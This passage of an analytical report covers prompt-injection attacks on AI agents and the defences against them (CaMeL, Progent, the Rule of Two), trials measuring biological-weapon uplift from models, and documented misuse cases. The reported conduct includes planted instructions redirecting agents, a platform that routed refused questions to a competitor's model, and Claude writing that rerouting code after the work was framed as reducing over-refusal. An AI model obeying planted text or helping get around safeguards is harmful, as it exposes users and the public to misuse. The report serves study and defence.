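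Models have improved since then. Kurakin and colleagues report that less than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest run by Gray Swan, the AI safety start-up, succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But they doubted that this meant the problem was solved, so they built a stronger attacker, a swarm of agents that work in teams and share notes on which attacks succeed.

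They tried it in 100 invented scenarios. In one, a user wants to book a tutoring session, and the planted text is meant to make the agent record health measurements instead. The most capable versions of the swarm could reliably make models follow planted instructions, including models that had done well in public tests. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash were especially vulnerable.

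The swarm's goals were harmless, and a model might have refused a dangerous one. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine harmless steps to reach a harmful goal. They also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's finished products. Most worryingly, every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. A defence that passes today's tests may therefore fail against later, more capable models.

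David C of the NCSC thinks that developers may never be able to remove the fault completely, as they can with SQL injection. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its authority. He advises developers to reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Software that controls weapons or a high-containment laboratory seems an obvious example of such a system.

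### Limiting what an agent can do

David C recommends protections that still work when the model has been fooled. He cites CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system writes the agent's planned tool use as a program in a restricted form of Python. It also labels each piece of data with its origin. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary software checks whether the rules allow data from that origin to be used that way.

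If an agent has a simple permission to send emails, planted text could get it to send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from, without recognising the attack. Willison, who is sceptical of most defences, calls CaMeL one of the few credible approaches.

Another design, Progent, limits the agent to a list of permitted actions. Its developers report that attacks tailored to it succeed about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. In the AutoDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but only Progent held up when the attacks adapted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies Progent's likely weak point as its use of a language model to decide when to add to the list.

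Such designs require the user's intent to be clear in advance. That is easy if the user asks the agent to pay a particular bill, but nearly impossible if the user tells it to follow whatever instructions are in an email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users let the material determine the agent's actions, and noted that people typically leave details out of their requests. Controls on actions also do little about misleading summaries, because planted text can change what an analyst believes about a ship without the agent doing anything forbidden.

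A cruder approach is to limit permissions. The US Army has spent at least $11 million on Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data a model can access. Under Meta's proposed "Rule of Two", an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted material, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A laboratory agent that reads papers from the web, controls the instruments and can start an experiment has all three, so the rule would require a person or some other reliable check to approve its actions.

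*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, includes a similar check. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect weapon systems before it takes effect.

Human approval works only if the person is paying attention and has evidence to check. Willison argues that leaving security decisions to ordinary users is unfair. When he tried ChatGPT's Atlas browser in October 2025, a feature that was supposed to make users watch the agent on sensitive sites didn't seem to switch on at his bank's website. A trained officer or laboratory manager should do better than a distracted user. But if they see only the agent's explanation of why an order is necessary, the planted text may have shaped that explanation, so they also need to see the order itself and the material that prompted it.

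## How much a model's help is worth to a weapon-maker

A forbidden answer is of little use to a weapon-maker if it is wrong or if they could have found it in a library. The third premise of the argument about public access is that a model gives real uplift. To test this, researchers have to compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with other resources.

### Compared with what?

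A model's help is usually compared with that of the internet, which Anthropic chose for its own trials because it is the easiest alternative to get. A textbook may be as accurate as a model but can't answer follow-up questions. An experienced colleague can answer them and also watch what goes wrong at the bench, so a person who has one may get little uplift from a chatbot. A lone attacker probably doesn't have one, since an expert asked to help with a weapon is likely to report it.

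Internet access is becoming harder to use as a baseline because search engines now show AI-written summaries, which researchers have to block to get a comparison group without AI.

The same uplift can also fairly be described as large or small. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems done at a computer. The blogger thinkingaides, in *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the novices still got most of the answers wrong. If these were the chances of completing a weapon, most attempts would still fail, but 120 more people in every 1,000 who tried would succeed.

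Uplift also depends on who is asking and what they want to make. A trained scientist can often spot errors in the model's answers that a novice would miss. A model may have learned about known weapons from their history, but there is no existing recipe for a new one. According to Digi24, untrained people would most likely try to use AI for existing pathogens and toxins, while specialists see designing entirely new ones as a longer-term risk from highly trained groups.

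### When an answer is dangerous

It's tempting to call any detailed answer about a deadly virus dangerous. But for the answer to bring someone closer to a weapon, four things have to be true:

1. The answer is correct, or correct enough for this person to use.
2. The person couldn't easily have found it elsewhere.
3. Knowledge is what the person lacks, not money, materials or equipment.
4. The person can carry it out.

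Information can be public and still difficult to use, so it is hard to say whether a person could have found an answer elsewhere. Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading advice, and that a website can't help a person who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. A model that picks out the one reliable method among fifty bad ones has helped, even if all the information in its answer was already public.

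*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times investigation from April that The Star reprinted, drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the Times. Some were with models that anyone could use. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested an unreleased model for an AI company. He said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, with a "deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He wants the companies to withhold much more biological information and share it only with approved users.

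The companies replied that the conversations weren't detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Google said its biologists had found that the information in Esvelt's Gemini chats was public and harmless. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act.

The Times also showed the transcripts to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the suggestions creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because their main difficulty is often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making the virus.

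Relman and Esvelt are well qualified to judge whether an answer is correct. But they also knew what to ask, which a beginner wouldn't, and the article describes no comparison with what the same person could have found through a search. One scientist got an 8,000-word answer that contained errors, but he believed it could still significantly help someone with bad intentions. A beginner might lose months to errors that an expert could correct. The companies' assurances are no easier to check, because the companies have products to defend and the Times withheld the most sensitive details.

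### Trials on paper

Controlled trials can compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, which transcripts can't do. In Anthropic's planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Everyone had the internet, and some also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who used the Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with the internet alone, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign of how much models had improved since.

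Zhang gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best available help. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards, which further supports the premise that people can get past them.

These trials show that models help beginners write better plans and solve more problems at a computer. Making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work.

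### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

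They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced virus particles and measured genetic material. The organisers told them what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

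The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

But with only nine successes in total, this measure couldn't show much. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, at the success rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

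Other results leaned towards the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far.

To make more use of the data, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical analysis that they designed after the main result. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many, but the estimated chance that AI helped was about 86%. The models probably helped a little, so it would be wrong to cite the trial as proof that they were useless, but a very large effect on tasks like these is unlikely.

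Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

### What it can tell us about later models

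One of the trial's authors notes in a post for the testing organisation METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Each trial therefore captures only one point in the models' development, and this one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The author argues for running such trials about twice a year, partly because models now beat experts on most of the written tests that developers once used to rule out danger.

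The trial did measure how well novices do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. If a later trial finds that AI raises the success rate by, say, 15 percentage points, people can compare that increase with this baseline. But no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites the 2025 trial and calls the laboratory evidence mixed.

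In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with SecureBio and RAND, took a second look at the old data. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported on the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which is the kind of problem a model ought to be good at.

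Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as asking for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and had then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 people completed the task, the group had seemed to lack practical skill. Measured against the 29 with a workable plan, those 12 successes give a success rate of 41% for the practical part.

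The models often gave wrong advice, which may have caused many of the failures that people blamed on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers think future trials could find greater uplift.

That seems likely, but the size of the change is hard to guess. The people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful, in which case better advice wouldn't bring everyone else up to 41%. 17 of the 29 had a workable plan and still didn't succeed.

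Recent tests of the models themselves also show mixed results. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. An agent running OpenAI's small o4-mini model also wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. A person with access to a robot could use this to avoid some of the work by hand. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published methods during real experiments. The models had to make each change and keep track of everything it affected later in the method. Claude Opus 5 came first with 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. A novice who relies on a 2026 model can therefore still get bad advice, and may not notice.

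### Does tacit knowledge protect us?

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Many biologists think the need for it is the main reason a chatbot can't turn a beginner into a weapon-maker. In the Times article, Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to the world's finest clocks and asked whether an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together.

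In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that relying on this barrier creates a false sense of security. They use the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to make an explosive, along with past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, to work out what a technical project needs to succeed. They argue that a language model can put those requirements into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about how to recover a live virus from commercially obtained DNA, judged the instructions accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

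The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical skills alone. But it is poor evidence that chatbots help weapon-makers, because the man did it years before chatbots existed. The case also involved chemistry, and someone who can make an explosive can't necessarily grow a virus.

The conversations with the models have a different weakness, which is that Brent and McKelvey could recognise a good answer and steer the models towards it. Most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed, even though they had newer models than Brent and McKelvey did.

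In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak make a narrower case that is easier to defend. They object to treating every kind of practical skill as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn to handle basic equipment in days with supervision, or weeks without; to carry out a whole procedure and spot common faults in weeks to months; and to diagnose an undocumented fault in years. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. As evidence that beginners can learn the basics, they cite the 7,500 students who each year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. But those students usually have teachers, which a lone attacker wouldn't have.

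The trial gives some support to each side. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which specialists had expected to be hard without a mentor. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic similarly found that everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks, with or without Claude, and it found no uplift from the model. The trial's DNA and virus tasks, however, were much harder than the specialists had predicted. A real attacker would also have to obtain an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which Active Site supplied, and join the separate tasks into one project, which nobody in the trial had to do.

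Basic technique therefore looks like a weak barrier, though not necessarily because of AI, since people can learn it from videos. But if beginners can pick up the manual work, more of the remaining difficulty lies in planning and troubleshooting, where a better model could help most.

### Help for trained scientists

Trained scientists already have the practical skill, and a model can help them in the laboratory. In a harmless example from OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard DNA procedure 79 times as efficient.

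There seems to be no large laboratory trial with trained scientists comparable to the one with novices. According to the METR post, such a trial would be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, it isn't obvious how to score research that nobody has done before, and work on dangerous subjects would need closer supervision.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, included an exercise for teams of experts. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario, which involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

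Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. The time savings are graders' estimates and participants' impressions, and the passages thezvi quotes include no comparison with a team that worked without AI. These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, which is a kind of uplift, but not that it helps them make a working weapon.

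### How developers grade the risk

Developers sort their models into levels by how much uplift they might provide, and apply stricter safeguards at higher levels. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could find little uplift every time, even if the total kept growing. The next level, "Critical", includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

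OpenAI first treated a model as High in this area in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to that degree. It treated GPT-5 the same way a month later, and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic has used stronger protections against CB-1 risks since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would provide such help. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company has since changed the CB-2 threshold.

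In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. The criticism is fair, because scores on the expert exercise have been rising from model to model, and a threshold with no stated number is easy to cross without noticing. The public version of the same model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, as Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

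No laboratory trial has yet measured the serious uplift that High and CB-1 are meant to detect. The METR post argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers probably take months to make.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the 2025 trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that risk would rise less than uplift, because hardly any of the people whom a model could help in a laboratory want to start an outbreak, and those who do would still need the materials and somewhere to work.

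## Documented attempts involving biology and toxins

The fourth premise of the argument about public access is that people who want weapons try to get a model's help. For biology and poisons, most of the public evidence comes from AI companies or people who have worked for them. Anthropic described five cases in its September 2026 misuse report and wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. Two months earlier, the Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of ChatGPT users who asked about biological weapons and poisons.

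### What counts as an attempt

Asking a model for help counts as an attempt to get a weapon if the person asking wants to hurt people, whether or not the model answers. The text of the conversation often doesn't reveal this purpose.

News stories about "chatbots and bioweapons" mix attempts at misuse with safety tests and ordinary curiosity. The Star reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, got chilling answers from an unreleased chatbot after an AI company hired him to look for weaknesses. Somebody who asks how a poison works and then closes the app is probably just curious. A scientist may spend months using a model on a project that could lead to a medicine or a weapon, while hiding who the work is for. The scientist may also not know the project's real purpose, as in the Soviet programme, in which case only the people in charge are attempting misuse.

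To identify a plot, an investigator needs more than a question about poison, such as a stated wish to kill or a record of the person buying materials. A provider usually has only the conversation and some account details. The police can look for more evidence, and the defence can challenge what they find at trial. The evidence from Anthropic and the Journal hasn't had that scrutiny, since it comes from a company's own investigators and from people who talked to reporters.

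A false identity is weak evidence of a bad purpose. In all five of Anthropic's cases, the users bypassed its regional restrictions, but any scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to do that to use Claude, even one working on a vaccine.

### The virologists' platform

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it new or stronger properties. It can help people develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

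Although the classifier had stopped every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic kept investigating because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. The investigation led to the platform that sent questions Claude refused to a competitor's model. The platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, with links to both civilian and military institutions. Its developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, and built the rerouting to keep those customers happy.

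Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists could still access Claude through services with zero data retention.

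The developers also wrote a test to run before releasing new versions of the platform. It sent questions that Claude normally rejects, and the new version failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented the work as a way to reduce over-refusal. A filter for dangerous biology would probably have found nothing to block in a request about software that routes messages.

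Claude later helped edit documents from the chikungunya research that described the changes to the virus as losses of function, not gains. Anthropic infers from these documents that the scientists had gone beyond seeking funding. This inference seems reasonable, though the edited text can't show how far the laboratory work had progressed.

In this case, Anthropic describes help with editing and programming. Anthropic couldn't see what the competitor's models told the virologists, and those answers may have mattered more.

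### Bird flu and the weaker models

The bird-flu researcher also used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, connecting through a server in the United States and signing up with a privacy-focused email service. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the model over several weeks.

The research concerned how bird flu adapts to mammals and why it can cause severe disease. So far the virus doesn't spread efficiently between people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections, and hardly anyone is immune. The results could help others recognise a dangerous natural strain early. But Anthropic worried that someone could use them to create a strain that spreads efficiently between people, and that the laboratory could have an accident.

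Claude helped plan studies, analyse data, interpret the scientific literature and edit the write-up. The plans were at a very early stage, but judging from the files, the group probably had samples of the virus. A credible institution seemed to be backing the researcher's work.

All of this involved Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic withdrew that model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model can do biology at an expert's level, so Anthropic rated the help as mostly clerical.

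The classifiers that kept the researcher off the stronger models probably made a difference, but it's hard to tell how much because Anthropic doesn't say how many requests those models refused. This protection also works only while the less guarded models are poor at biology. If a later small model can do what Opus does now, the developer will have to put the same filters on it.

### A grant application in an hour

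One customer of the reseller that Anthropic discovered used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application for research at a state-linked laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and what to do if something went wrong. The work took about an hour.

The classifier didn't block any of it. The stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus, and Anthropic accepts that this made the request look legitimate. It points out that someone could use the same knowledge to preserve or strengthen the virus. The applicants said they had access to high-containment facilities and planned to work with live viruses.

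Of the five cases, this one most clearly shows a strong model doing work that normally takes a scientist's thinking, but it's hard to say how much uplift Claude gave. Trained virologists were already writing grant applications without chatbots, so the model may only have saved them some time. An application is also only a proposal, which a funder can reject and an experiment can prove wrong. Still, this customer got a whole research plan from a strong model in an hour, while the bird-flu researcher spent weeks getting mostly clerical help from weak ones. The classifier treated the two so differently because of how their work looked, and it couldn't check either person's intentions.

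The reseller's account had a randomly generated email address and shared some of its internet connections with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Its users exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Because these users were unrelated customers, someone who examined only the account's overall activity could easily have missed one grant application.

### Venoms and toxins

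The last two cases involve toxins, which can poison people but don't spread from person to person.

One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals, and then software for designing new molecules based on them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the catalogued toxins could also be starting points for substances that paralyse. The countries in the Australia Group, which tries to keep the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons from spreading, have agreed to control exports of related toxins.

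Anthropic had other reasons to be suspicious. The researcher's work was part of a state-supported programme, and international assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxins at that location. The researcher also cited articles about the dual-use problem, which shows an awareness of the danger, but a conscientious scientist would cite them too.

The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The work also included a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus that the World Health Organization prioritises because of its epidemic potential. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to describe the toxin and the virus vaguely.

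That instruction is probably the most suspicious detail in the five cases, but it doesn't prove there was a weapons project, since scientists also hide unpublished work from rivals. The vague wording was meant for the people who would read the progress reports. Anthropic describes the case as one where researchers accidentally disclosed secrets to a model, so Claude apparently received information that those readers didn't.

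The classifier allowed most of this work in both cases, as Anthropic had intended, because Anthropic had designed it to target novices and known weapons, not trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic says no classifier can allow the medical uses of such research while blocking the harmful ones, because a classifier can't reliably detect the user's intent.

Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region, so a scientist doing the same work in a supported country might not have been banned.

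### How much the five cases prove

Anthropic concludes that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" are doing significant dual-use work, routinely bypass its controls to use Claude for it, and often know that the work could be misused. It does not claim that any of these people meant harm, or that the cases are a sign that anyone is about to carry out a biological attack with Claude's help. It describes them as working scientists and withholds the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them in danger.

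None of the five cases is a proven attempt to get a weapon by the strict definition. They show that scientists with laboratories want these models badly enough to use false identities and pay resellers, and such people could act on good advice. But the cases don't show that these scientists want to hurt someone, which is the hardest part of the fourth premise.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such work is. Its 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions is a better guide. The activity was mostly civilian science, and only some of the work had notable dual-use potential, so a state laboratory's use of Claude is not in itself a sign of weapons work. However, the sweep could count only activity that Anthropic could connect to an institution, and the virologists' platform existed partly to prevent such connections.

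ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, simplifies the story. It uses the chikungunya application as its example of biological misuse, and the classifier did block that request. But "blocked" is too strong a word for the cases as a whole, because Claude gave some help in all five, including writing a grant application, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

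ABC News notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, so the company had an obvious interest in showing that it catches misuse. The cases also suit its argument that the only safe way to offer advanced biology is through programmes for trusted users. Outsiders can't check its account without the names. Still, the account is easier to believe because it includes embarrassing details, such as the operator's return within days and the code that Claude wrote to help people avoid Claude's refusals.

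None of the biological cases involved the newer Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger biological safeguards. Those safeguards may have kept such users away, or some users may have got past them unnoticed.

### What the Wall Street Journal found

The Journal published its investigation on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Users around the world asked ChatGPT about biological weapons after OpenAI made it more capable in the summer of 2025, and some got detailed answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but, according to the Journal, reported none of them to the authorities.

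*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) lists the sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the specialists judged some answers "deadly accurate".

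Pearl points out that the Journal doesn't fully explain how the questions were detected, though it strongly implies that they came from ordinary users rather than authorised testers. According to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a detailed Romanian summary of the investigation, people put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. Sources familiar with the conversations said it was unclear whether these people were trying to make weapons or only wanted to see what the chatbots would do.

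In one exception, a user asked ChatGPT about making a poison, got detailed instructions and then said they intended to kill their parents. Antena 3 reports that OpenAI suspended this account too without telling the authorities. This comes closer to a plot than anything Anthropic describes, because the user named the intended victims. It would be reckless to assume that the user was joking, though people do write shocking things to chatbots to see what happens. The summary doesn't say that the user obtained any materials.

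OpenAI says it notifies the authorities when it believes a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others. No US federal law requires it to report such users. The summaries don't explain why a threat against named relatives didn't meet the company's test.

Most of the questions were about poisons, according to OpenAI's figures. A poison is much less dangerous to the public than a contagious virus, but a poisoner may be targeting only one person and probably needs much less skill. According to Antena 3's summary, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, makes a similar distinction. He thinks a lone attacker with some university biology could use a model to help plan a targeted attack with few victims, while a terrorist group with money and larger aims could use it as an expert adviser.

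"Deadly accurate" answers don't necessarily give uplift. Gizmodo, which published Pearl's article, suggested that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. This is a guess, because nobody has tested what these users could have found on their own.

It would help to know how many people asked for help and received none. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* says that OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests, but Pearl, The Decoder and Antena 3 summarise the same investigation without mentioning this, so the claim warrants caution.

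ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, or more than 900 billion a year. If 500 users had each sent ten questions about poisons or biological weapons in a year, those 5,000 questions would be about one in every 180 million requests.

### The dispute over GPT-5's risk rating

According to The Decoder's summary, the Journal also reported that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees had kept finding worrying answers after the release.

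The reported downgrade would be serious because a "High" rating under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stricter safeguards. But it is hard to reconcile with what the company has published. According to the GPT-5 system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety, OpenAI treats gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry and has activated the corresponding safeguards. A copy of the card from May 2026, months after the reported downgrade, still includes this statement.

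Both accounts could be true. The Journal's sources may have meant an internal assessment separate from the public rating, or another version of GPT-5, since the card's statement covers only gpt-5-thinking. Or OpenAI may have lowered the rating and left the old document online. In February 2026 it treated a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in biology, so it was still using that rating.

An OpenAI spokeswoman reportedly said that the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or plans that could hurt people, evaluates every model before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* also quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's safety measures have become "significantly stronger". None of these statements addresses the alleged downgrade. Safeguards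 could also be stronger today and still have been weak in 2025, when the users got their answers.

What ChatGPT told people matters more than the argument about the label. If the Journal's sources are right, a model that OpenAI had publicly put in its High category still gave some users instructions that a high-school student could follow. The rating required OpenAI to build strong safeguards but couldn't guarantee that they would work.

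### Few of these people needed a jailbreak

Much of the public discussion is about clever prompts that trick a model. The people in these cases mostly got help in other ways.

| Who | How they got help | Was there a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' platform | False identities and locations; a competitor's model for questions that Claude refused | Possibly, for some of the programming and editing |
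| Bird-flu researcher | False location; weaker models | Anthropic describes none |
| Poxvirus applicant | A reseller's account and a legitimate-looking request | No sign of one, as the classifier allowed the work |
| Venom and toxin researchers | False locations and projects with medical aims | No sign of one, as Anthropic hadn't designed the classifier to stop such work |
| ChatGPT users | Questions to the public chatbot | Unknown |

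The case of the virologists' platform is uncertain because Claude might have refused the programming and editing if the users had fully explained the project. Anthropic says that people in these cases explicitly tried to evade its classifiers, but it doesn't report giving Claude the same tasks with an honest description, so it is unclear whether the wording made the difference.

The ChatGPT conversations are harder to classify, because the summaries don't show whether users asked outright or kept talking until the model complied. According to Antena 3, OpenAI's staff had learned from early tests that ChatGPT sometimes failed to follow its rules after a longer conversation.

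So most of the evidence here for the first premise, that people can defeat or avoid the safeguards, is of people avoiding them. A model that no one could jailbreak would still have helped with the poxvirus application and the venom catalogue, because its developer allowed that kind of work. The virologists could also still have taken their refused questions to another company.

The four premises also don't clearly hold for any one person. Anthropic's scientists had training, and some had laboratories, but there is no proof that they wanted to hurt anyone. The ChatGPT user threatened to kill their parents, but we don't know whether this person had the materials or the skill to do it. Someone with the intent, skill and materials would be much more dangerous, and might also be more careful about what they typed.

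### What nobody records

The numbers in these reports may be higher or lower than the number of real attempts. The figure of "hundreds of users" includes an unknown number of people who never meant to harm anyone, and it leaves out everyone OpenAI failed to notice.

The known cases may not be typical. Companies find people who trigger a filter, share an internet connection with a banned account or openly say what they want. They would not find someone in these ways who asks only harmless-looking questions from a normal account. A successful jailbreak may be harder to find than a failed one if it evades the same classifier that is meant to detect misuse. This could partly explain why jailbreaks are common in tests but rare in these cases.

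In other attempts, investigators have no transcripts to read because the user runs an open-weight model or uses a service with zero data retention.

Anthropic discovered its biggest biological case largely by luck. The chikungunya request would normally have gone through the virologists' platform, which hid its users' questions from Anthropic. This request reached Anthropic's classifier by another route, and the investigation that followed exposed the platform.

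## Documented attempts involving explosives, missiles and drones

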